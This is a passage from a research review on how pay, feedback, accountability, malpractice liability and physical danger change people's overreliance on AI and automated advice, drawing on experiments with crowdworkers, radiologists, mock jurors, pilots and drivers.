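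A larger bonus can therefore lead people to spend more time and attention on a problem without improving their judgment. Enke and colleagues suggest that high pay makes people less likely to settle for their first intuition, but doesn't give them a method they lack. Someone who reconsiders the price of the ball can notice that 10 and 110 don't add up to 110. But another two minutes with the mammogram figures may not help a person who doesn't know how to combine them.

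People can also respond to higher stakes by following the AI less or more often, whether or not its advice is right. Following it less improves their results only if the AI is less accurate than they are, and following it more helps only if the AI is more accurate. Better judgment about advice would mean accepting more of the right advice and rejecting more of the wrong advice.

### Less use of bad advice

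Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found a clearer response to pay in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and some could get advice from a language model that was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

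Study 3, with 843 people, reminded these participants of the payments at every question. Where AI advice was available, the payments reduced requests for it from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. People without AI were right 27–28% of the time, with or without the payments. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically and the payments raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so some people must have disregarded advice they had seen.

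In both studies, the payments reduced the damage that AI advice did to accuracy. Study 2, in which participants read about the payments only once, did not detect such a change, but participants with money at stake still asked for advice less often and gave more right answers.

The payments did much less to restore people's willingness to admit ignorance. In Study 3, "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among people without it. Because a right answer gained 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, declining was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was below 50%. Participants with AI and money at stake were right 16% of the time and declined 8% of the time, so they were wrong 76% of the time. At the stated rates, they would have lost an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI would have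 lost only about 3 cents, and answering "I don't know" throughout would have cost nothing.

Participants may have kept answering because they were overconfident. Study 2 asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When they had AI and money was at stake, their average rating was 73.5, but they were right only 17% of the time. Someone who believes they have about a 70% chance of being right has good reason to answer, and more reason if the payment rises.

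The experiment also can't show that participants became better judges of advice. Because the AI was almost always wrong, anything that made them use it less would have raised their accuracy, including a general distrust of computers. If the AI had been right most of the time, relying on it less might have lowered their accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test reliable advice and that their payments were modest.

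Shaw and Nave's experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) is more informative on this point because it mixed right and wrong advice. Their Study 3 gave 450 people on Prolific seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. On six questions, participants could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random. The control group of 212 received no bonus or feedback. The other 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

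With pay and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). This pattern fits better judgment, because a general loss of trust would have made them reject more right answers too. However, these rates cover only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and pay or feedback may have changed who did so and when.

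Accuracy still depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. With pay and feedback, participants were right 81.0% of the time when the AI was set to give the right answer and 45.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, compared with 68.5% and 30.7% in the control group. The gap narrowed only from about 38 points to about 36. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it narrowed from about 50 to 44. Pay and feedback made participants better at the questions in general, but reduced the effect of the AI's errors less than the doubling of rejections suggests.

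The design also can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback. Someone who learns that the AI's last answer was wrong has a reason to doubt the next one, even if no money is involved. People also learn from feedback that the obvious answer to this kind of question is often wrong.

Each participant in Shaw and Nave's experiment answered one question without AI. Accuracy on that question was 64.2% with pay and feedback and 42.4% in the control group, a difference of almost 22 points. In Nairobi, raising the bonus to a month's income improved performance on similar questions by only 10 points, and the ordinary bonus made no significant difference compared with no bonus. The participants and questions differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment came from the feedback rather than the 20 cents.

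### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments. The AI error rate is the share of advice that was wrong, and the last column gives the effect of the higher stakes.

| Experiment | Task and sample | AI error rate | Higher stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haduong and Smith, 2024 version | Fake hotel reviews, 85 people | 50% | 80 cents lost per error, against 10 cents or flat pay | RAIR slightly higher, RSR and accuracy no better |
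| Haduong and Smith, 2025 version | Fake hotel reviews, 302 people | 50% | 80 cents lost per error, on top of 50 cents per right answer | Longer decisions, mostly worse use of advice, accuracy about the same |
| Johnson | Invented creatures, 52 people | 30% | £4.50 bonus, 90% target and grave disease, against £1.50, 75% and mild disease | Longer decisions, more overreliance, accuracy no better |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | Film details, 843 people | Almost 100% | 10 cents gained or lost per answer, against nothing | Fewer requests for advice, accuracy with AI up from 11% to 16% |
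| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | Reasoning questions, 450 people | About 50% | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, plus feedback | Rejection of wrong advice up from 20% to 42% |
| Enke and colleagues | Reasoning questions, 1,236 people | No AI | $130 bonus, against $1.30 | Decisions 39% longer, clear improvement on one type of question only |

The results are easiest to reconcile if higher pay helps only when checking can reveal the error. A person can check an answer to the bat-and-ball question with simple addition, and pay improved performance on such questions with and without AI. People could also check the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues, and a reward of 50 cents rather than one cent reduced overreliance there. A hotel review can't be checked in a comparable way. In the 2025 version, several participants admitted to guessing, while others looked for typos or tried to sense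 human emotion. Participants spent more time under threat of a penalty, but the extra time did not help.

The film questions are a partial exception, since people couldn't check the details by thinking harder. They could still do better by ignoring an adviser that was nearly always wrong, or perhaps by looking up the answers. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked them up.

Johnson's experiment fits less well, because the symptoms were visible and participants could download the tutorial, so closer inspection should have helped. Johnson suggests that the images were so complicated that people were unsure of their own diagnoses, and that pressure then led them to defer to the AI. This is plausible, since someone who examines an ambiguous image for longer may doubt their own reading more without finding any new evidence against the machine's. Such an effect would matter for radiology,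 where many images are ambiguous, but a study that had 52 participants and changed three things at once is too weak to establish it.

Feedback probably explains part of the difference too. Only Shaw and Nave told participants after every answer in the main task whether they had been right, and theirs is the only AI experiment in the table where participants clearly improved both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Other results suggest that pay works less well without feedback. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, a bonus for accuracy did not make human raters more accurate overall, with or without AI assistance, and did not significantly reduce overreliance, but it did reduce the benefit they got from the assistance. A direct test would give one group pay, another feedback, a third both and a fourth neither.

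There is less evidence that it matters whether pay is framed as a gain or a loss. Haduong and Smith chose deductions because earlier research had found that people respond more strongly to a possible loss than to an equal gain. The threat of a loss might make people anxious rather than careful, which could explain why performance did not improve with these deductions or with Johnson's shrinking bonus. But accuracy rose when Marcoccia and colleagues deducted money for errors. Shaw and Nave's participants, who could only gain, improved, but the Nairobi students, who also could only gain, mostly did not. None of these experiments offered the same amount to one group as a gain and to another as a loss. Even in the 2025 hotel-review experiment, the deduction increased the total at stake, so framing and amount changed together.

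Holstein and colleagues paid people extra for working without the AI. None of these experiments did, so they are a fairer test of whether people respond to the cost of being wrong. The acceptance threshold predicts that people should rely less on a weak AI as that cost rises, and on the film questions they did. The other experiments suggest that the prediction is of limited use when people can't tell how weak the AI is.

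### Cents, a month's income and a career

The financial stakes in the AI experiments were small. A participant in the film study could win or lose at most 60 cents. In the study by Shaw and Nave, seven right answers earned $1.40 and seven lottery entries. The largest bonus was $2 in the 2024 hotel-review experiment and £4.50 in Johnson's study. Even under the harshest rule in the 2025 hotel-review experiment, getting all eight reviews right earned only $10.40 more than getting all eight wrong, before any top-up.

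The $130 bonus in Nairobi was far larger, but students who missed it lost nothing they already had. A radiologist who lost their licence with 20 years left to work would lose 240 months of income, while the students could miss out on about one month's. It isn't obvious how to express a patient's death, or a driver's own, in months of income. The experiments' results disagree, and even if they agreed, extending a trend from bonuses of ten cents and £4.50 to stakes this high would be guesswork.

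The finding about effort probably carries over better than any of the numbers, because in a hospital, too, looking harder cannot reveal an invisible error. But participants in the experiments could do little with extra effort except look longer at the same review or picture. A worried radiologist can compare earlier scans, ask a colleague or recommend a biopsy, and a worried driver can slow down or switch the automation off. Higher stakes could improve decisions outside the laboratory by leading people to take these steps, even where they would not improve anyone's judgment of the AI's answer.

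## Accountability, records and legal liability

Those payments did not require participants to explain their answers. A participant who misjudged a hotel review lost 80 cents whether they had followed the AI, overruled it or guessed. Accountability is less predictable, because a person may later have to justify a decision to a reviewer who decides what to ask and which mistakes to blame them for. The reviewer usually sees only what is on record, and often already knows how the case turned out.

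Accountability can therefore push people away from an AI's advice or toward it. People have a reason to check the advice if their supervisor wants right answers and can see whether they checked. If the supervisor looks only at cases where someone overruled the AI, people are safest if they never overrule it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people who must answer for their decisions often try harder and decide better, but can decide worse when they guess what a third party would prefer.

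A little arithmetic shows how this differs from pay. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI about a scan and thinks the AI has a probability p of being right. Wrongly overruling it would cost the radiologist an amount C_over, and wrongly following it would cost C_follow. Overruling then has an expected cost of p × C_over, and following has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_follow. Overruling is the cheaper choice when:

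p < C_follow/(C_follow + C_over)

If wrongly following the AI and wrongly overruling it are equally bad for the radiologist, they should follow the AI whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A larger bonus for accuracy makes both mistakes worse by the same amount, so this threshold doesn't change. But if wrongly overruling the AI is three times as bad as wrongly following it, the threshold falls to 25%. A radiologist who gives the AI a 30% chance of being right will then follow it even though they believe it is probably wrong. If wrongly following is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%, and they will sometimes overrule an AI they believe is probably right.

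### Students and pilots in simulated flight

The best-known evidence that accountability can reduce overreliance comes from aviation research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes the kind of task used. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and had to press a button at each of 100 events. Half had an aid that announced the events. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

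The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Students who said the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of .66). But they said this after the session, so some may have been explaining their errors rather than describing what had caused them.

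In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors from automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability covered whether the students' responses were right. Someone accountable only for speed would have had little reason to check a gauge before responding. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a similar benefit among 52 undergraduates in a simulated combat task. Participants made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated this difference.

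A duty to check seems to have less effect if nobody asks about it afterwards. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify each instruction reduced errors, and telling students they must verify instructions did not clearly help either. Only students who had learned beforehand about the errors people make with such aids followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

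Professional pilots, who are used to answering for their decisions, also followed false alerts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert, even though researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Some may have reasoned that ignoring a real fire would be worse than losing an engine they could do without, but they could have checked for the other signs first.

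In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for how they used the automation in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers looked back through the data, they found that pilots who *felt* accountable had checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 conference abstract covering parallel experiments with students and pilots, also links feeling accountable to fewer errors.

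Careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable, so that link doesn't show that feeling accountable makes pilots careful. It still suggests why the researchers' instructions made so little difference. Airline pilots already work under inspection, and those in the study knew researchers were watching, so telling them they were accountable may have added very little. Students and anonymous crowdworkers start with almost no accountability, so any benefit found among them is probably larger than what a hospital would gain by reminding its radiologists that they are responsible for their reports.

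### When the AI's answer stays on file

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI may leave evidence of it in the patient's file. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether this affects how radiologists read X-rays. Six radiologists with one to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the images showed lung cancer, but the researchers did not tell the radiologists this proportion.

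The first session had no AI. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each image "Normal" or "Abnormal". It was wrong on 12 images, calling four cancers normal and eight cancer-free images abnormal. In one of these sessions, the radiologists believed that the AI's results would be deleted. In the other two, they believed that the results would be kept in the patient's file, and in the last session a box also outlined the suspicious area on every image labelled abnormal. The table shows the errors on the 12 images with wrong advice. A miss means not recommending a CT scan for a patient with cancer, and a false alarm means recommending one for a patient without cancer.

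| Session | Misses (4 images) | False alarms (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice from the AI increased misses far more than the expectation that its result would be kept on record did. Misses rose by 24 percentage points when the radiologists expected the AI's result to be deleted and by 30 points when they expected it to be kept. The difference between kept and deleted was not significant for misses (p = 0.13), but it was for false alarms (p = 0.03).

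Even the significant difference is fragile. The researchers analysed only five of the six radiologists, because the sixth had partly seen through the cover story and hadn't noticed whether results were kept or deleted. Each session therefore had only 20 readings for misses and 40 for false alarms. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't convert exactly into counts. But a gap of 5.5 points is about two readings out of 40, so the effect might have disappeared if one radiologist had judged two images differently.

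The radiologists expected someone to judge their accuracy in every session, including the "deleted" one. An experimenter read each AI result aloud and wrote down the radiologist's answer. The radiologists also believed that the researchers, one of them a senior thoracic radiologist, would compare their performance with their colleagues'. They still followed a good deal of wrong advice. The experiment tested only the additional effect of an entry in the patient's file. That entry was imaginary, since no patient was waiting for the result and nobody could sue. Bernstein and colleagues call their inability to imitate the real consequences their most important limitation.

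They nevertheless suspect that the effects are larger in clinical practice. One of their reasons is that they paired the wrong advice with images that radiologists would tend to get right unaided, which should have made the radiologists harder to mislead. That fits the four cancers, of which the radiologists missed almost none without AI, but not the eight cancer-free images, for which they recommended an unnecessary scan about half the time even without AI. In a real hospital, radiologists could also harm a patient, which might make them more careful. Radiologists could well fear the record more in practice than in this experiment, but that doesn't mean they would over-rely on AI more overall.

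### What mock jurors punish

How much a radiologist should fear the record depends partly on how a court would interpret it. In the United States, 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involve diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. Payments averaged $344,197 in cases from 2010 to 2025. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a British review in which most claims against radiology alleged a missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour. An unnecessary CT scan has downsides too, but is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

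Jurors also judge a miss with the benefit of hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. If an AI marked the abnormality at the time, the patient's lawyer can add that it had been pointed out to the radiologist too.

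Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how AI affects judgments of a radiologist's liability in an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered the radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Bernstein warned that this could be worse for a radiologist than missing the same abnormality without AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had made the same mistake. Telling them the AI's error rates also helped the radiologist, presumably because it reminded them that AI systems raise false alarms.

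The follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), compared two ways for a radiologist to use AI. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that breaks down blood clots, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued. In one version, the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible. In the other, the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

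Of the participants who read about a single reading, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) of those who read about two. The 22-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In both versions the radiologist overruled the same correct warning and made the same mistake, but participants were more forgiving when the radiologist had first read the images without the AI. Participants in the hotel-review experiment also made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. A hospital that adopted this order could measure how the AI changes its radiologists' decisions, but it would lose some of the time AI is supposed to save.

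These percentages don't predict trial results, because participants decided alone after reading a short case description, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. The AI in the 2026 experiment was also right, and AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too. The experiments measured how jurors judge radiologists, not how radiologists read scans. Baird told Radiology Business, in *Medical malpractice and AI*, that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI, since a mistaken disagreement would count against them. The verdicts support that claim, but the 2023 experiment is only weak evidence that radiologists act on the incentive.

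The legal incentive to agree with the AI also applies mainly when the AI flags a scan. If the radiologist agrees and the AI is wrong, the patient has an unnecessary follow-up scan. If the radiologist dismisses the flag and the AI is right, the result is the kind of case jurors judge most harshly, so agreeing is legally safer. When the AI calls a scan normal, recommending follow-up is still the legally safe choice, but it means overruling the AI. Agreeing offers only partial protection, in that jurors are more lenient when the AI missed the abnormality too. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make radiologists accept more false alarms from AI, but not necessarily more false reassurance. The 2023 results fit the first half of this prediction. Misses moved slightly in the direction of agreement with the AI, but too little to count for or against the second half.

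### Judging a doctor's choice of treatment

In decisions about treatment, the AI's support seems to protect a doctor more generally. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and extends it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. The analysis covers answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

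Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

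| Participants | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Non-standard dose, AI for it | Non-standard dose, AI against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For a given dose, participants in all three samples rated the doctor higher when the AI had recommended that dose. Among US adults, the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among the German physicians, who resemble the experts a German court would consult, it raised the rating more for a non-standard dose (0.76 points) than for a standard one (0.24 points, which was not significant). The differences are modest, and even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. But they are in the same direction as the radiology verdicts, and they suggest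 that the pressure isn't limited to American juries.

### Which way the laboratory errs

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that managers and other outsiders may blame people for bad outcomes even when those people were right to trust a system. People who expect this have a reason to intervene more than they should. Drivers who supervise partial automation may be in this position. After a crash, the police, an insurer or a court may well ask why the driver didn't take over, whereas nobody asks a driver to justify taking the wheel unnecessarily.

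The evidence therefore doesn't show, in general, whether laboratory experiments overstate or understate overreliance by leaving out accountability. They probably overstate it for drivers, if accountability matters at all in the moment before a crash. For radiologists, the direction depends on the AI's mistake. Experiments probably understate how often radiologists would accept a wrong "abnormal", because agreeing is the legally safe choice. For a wrong "normal", the evidence doesn't favour either direction. Even when they expected no record of the AI's advice, the radiologists in the 2023 experiment missed about a quarter of the cancers it labelled normal, so a good deal of overreliance would probably remain whatever hospitals did with their records of that advice.

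## Physical danger: driving simulators, test tracks and roads

A lawsuit comes months or years after a decision, but a driver who supervises automation also faces a danger that can arrive within seconds and kill them. Radiologists don't face this kind of danger, so its absence from experiments matters mainly for research on driving. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to a real crash, so most experiments on drivers taking over from automation use simulators.

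A simulator removes the risk of injury to drivers, passengers and pedestrians, and with it most of the driver's fear. Fear could make drivers watch the road more closely and respond sooner, though it could also make them brake or steer too hard. Many simulators stand still, so the driver can't feel the car slow down or drift. Motion platforms, which tilt and shift the cab, reproduce only part of that feeling. In a real car, someone looking at a phone may feel that something is wrong before they see it.

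Some experiments also reward behaviour that would be dangerous on a road. In *Adaptive automation*, people drove a simulator for about six minutes at a time on an easy track without other traffic. They received a score for a second task, but no penalty for leaving their lane. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have focused on the second task more than they would in real life.

This suggests that simulators exaggerate how inattentive drivers are and how slowly they react. But people in a simulator know that researchers are watching them and that something will probably happen before the session ends, so they may be more alert than a commuter on a familiar road. The overall error could go in either direction, so direct comparisons with real driving are valuable.

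### Absolute and relative validity

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, distinguish two ways a simulator can match the road. It has absolute validity if an effect is the same size in both, and relative validity if the effect goes in the same direction and the conditions rank in the same order, even if the sizes differ.

Suppose drivers in a simulator take 4.0 seconds to resume control after a message on a screen and 3.0 seconds after a spoken one. If the times on the road are also 4.0 and 3.0 seconds, the simulator has absolute validity for this task. If they are 3.0 and 2.4 seconds, it has only relative validity. The spoken message is still better, but both simulator times are too long, and the benefit on the road is 0.6 seconds rather than 1.0. If the screen message works better on the road, the simulator has neither kind of validity.

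An engineer needs only relative validity to choose between the two messages, but needs the actual times, including those of the slowest drivers, to decide how many seconds before a motorway exit the car should give the message.

### Takeovers in a simulator and on a motorway

Eriksson and colleagues compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 others on two English motorways. The simulator was a stationary Jaguar cab with a wide projected view. The motorway drivers used a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. In both settings, a computer-generated voice and a display prompted drivers to take control or hand it back every 30 to 45 seconds. There was no emergency, and the researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

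Drivers took a median of 4.56 seconds to resume manual control in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the motorway, about a third less. Drivers also handed control to the automation faster on the motorway (3.18 seconds, compared with 4.20 in the simulator). In each setting, some drivers were very slow to resume control, with the longest takeover lasting 25.75 seconds in the simulator and 15.41 seconds on the motorway.

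A greater sense of risk may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also used different controls. Simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen in the centre of the dashboard, while Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk beside it. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra training and had used driver assistance before, unlike the simulator drivers. Eriksson and colleagues think the setting mattered most, because earlier comparisons of other in-car tasks had found differences of a similar size. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. It also provides little evidence about driving alone, since a safety driver sat beside every Tesla driver on the motorway.

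The paper also overstates the statistical significance of the difference. With groups of 12 and 26 drivers, a rank test on one median per driver can't give a Z-value above about 4.9, but the paper reports 10.4. The test apparently counted each driver's repeated responses as if they came from different people. A gap of a second and a half is probably real anyway.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the simulator lacked absolute validity but had strong relative validity. Their main evidence is a correlation of .97 between takeover times in the two settings. Nobody drove in both. The researchers paired each motorway driver with a simulator driver of the same gender and a similar age, and evened out the number of responses. They then pooled the times from each setting, sorted both lists from fastest to slowest and correlated the lists. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether people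 who were slow in the simulator would also be slow on the road.

Two sorted lists always rise together, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. For example, a large sample of numbers from a bell curve and an unrelated sample of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of about .98 if both were sorted. The correlation of .97 shows that the two sets of takeover times had a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. It doesn't show that a better warning or a distracting task would have the same effect in both places, which relative validity requires.

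The experiment does allow one comparison in both settings. In the simulator, resuming control took 0.36 seconds longer than handing it over, but on the motorway it took 0.10 seconds less. The different controls could easily explain this small reversal, so we wouldn't read much into it, but the comparison is closer to a test of relative validity than the correlation is.

### What 129 studies say about setting

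*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used real cars. The average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the studies by how realistic their equipment was. Average takeover times were 2.67 seconds with simple desktop simulators, 2.84 seconds with instrumented cabs or wide screens, and 2.57 seconds with motion platforms or real cars. Realism didn't predict takeover time in their statistical model either.

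The meta-analysis suggests that a more elaborate simulator doesn't change takeover times much, but it can't show whether a real road does, because its most realistic category contains 40 studies with motion platforms and only five with real cars. If takeovers in those five had been a full second faster than in the other 40, the average for the category would have fallen by only about a tenth of a second (assuming each study contributed equally).

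Zhang and colleagues warn that drivers in a simulator could be slower to take over because they perceive little risk. They expect the direction of effects to be more trustworthy than the takeover times.

### Adding danger to an experiment

Simulators and roads differ in many ways besides danger. A cleaner experiment would keep the task the same and change only the danger. Steffen Hösterey's dissertation describes a way to do this in virtual reality, where a mistake can lead to a simulated fall.

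Participants wore a headset and played an operator who repairs transmitters on another planet. For each repair, they had to walk along a narrow ramp, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Before stepping out, they had to work out which atmospheric condition threatened the ramp and apply the right protective coating. If they chose wrongly and didn't turn back in time, the ramp broke and they fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white.

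An automated aid only narrowed down the possible diagnoses for 31 people, so they still had to check some instrument readings themselves. It gave the other 34 a complete diagnosis and named the ingredients of the coating. The researchers told everyone that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify its diagnosis. They measured reliance by the share of the necessary readings that participants checked.

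People with the complete diagnosis checked fewer readings than the other group at both heights, but the gap was smaller at 70 metres (d = 0.69) than at half a metre (d = 0.94). They also checked less as the session went on, but this decline was much weaker at 70 metres. Height didn't change how much participants said they trusted the aid, so they were apparently more careful high up because a mistake seemed worse, not because they thought one was more likely.

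This is only moderate support for the idea that experiments without danger overstate how readily people accept an automated answer. The same people worked at both heights in alternating blocks, which would have made the contrast hard to ignore. The researchers also excluded three participants who had never checked anything and who may have been the most reliant people in the sample. The aid was never wrong, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether danger helped them catch errors.

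The effect might also fade. Participants rated the ramp as less risky at the end of the session than at the beginning, especially at 70 metres. If an hour or so of safe crossings can make a virtual drop less frightening, years of safe driving could presumably make a motorway less frightening too.

Hösterey's dissertation also tested whether trust explains why people's behaviour depends on a system's reliability. Only one of the trust measures, a single question, explained this link, and only when there was a risk of falling. Trust questionnaires given in experiments without danger are therefore a poor guide to what people would do when they could get hurt.

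In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot during a simulated fire. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and it did this badly for half of them. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off an alarm. Everyone followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail. Some may have suspected that the fire was part of the experiment, but the result is still a reason not to assume that danger makes people sceptical of machines. In an emergency, people have little time to think of an alternative, and a robot that seems to know the way may look like the safest choice.

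### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

Test tracks fall between simulators and roads in physical danger. The car and its movements are real, but the obstacles are soft and there is usually no other traffic. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues used a track to study how drivers respond when automation works perfectly for half an hour and then doesn't avoid an obstacle.

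The 106 participants all worked for Volvo Cars, though not on driving automation. Each supervised a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After about 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The participant then had about three seconds before reaching it. They could also have seen it briefly about 14 seconds before reaching it, while driving through a curve.

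In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car began to brake.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver about the obstacle. The researchers also added instructions and reminders. In the second experiment, drivers read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility and the car's limits. In the third, drivers learned in half an hour of training, usually in a classroom, that the system didn't detect objects on the road. Drivers got a warning when they looked away for too long, and half of those in the third experiment also got one when they took their hands off the wheel.

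| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Watch the road | Bag | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Training | Watch the road | Bag | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Training | Watch the road | Car | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Car | 5 of 15 (33%) |

In total, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Victor and colleagues describe all of them as having their eyes on it. This is slightly too strong, since six of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. But inattention can't explain most of the crashes, because the other ten, and all five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment, looked at the road for the whole of the last five seconds.

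The reminders did make people look at the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders watched the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. No driver in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds at a time.

The effect of the reminders and instructions on the number of crashes is less clear. They didn't prevent every crash, but no group faced an obstacle without any reminders in a car that failed to brake, so nobody knows whether far more than 28% of drivers would have crashed without this help. Reminders to hold the wheel made no visible difference (nine of 30 drivers crashed with them and seven of 30 without), but with so few drivers, the true effect could be anything from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more.

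Most of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they realized too late that they needed to act. Across both experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings afterward, so some who crashed may have been explaining their inaction. Still, their account is plausible. They saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else for half an hour.

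Real danger would probably have changed the behaviour of some of these drivers. A few who hit the bag pointed out that this was a controlled test and that a collision probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two of the five said they had decided not to intervene. A backup safety driver was also in the car. People who reasoned like this would have had a much stronger motive to brake on a public road.

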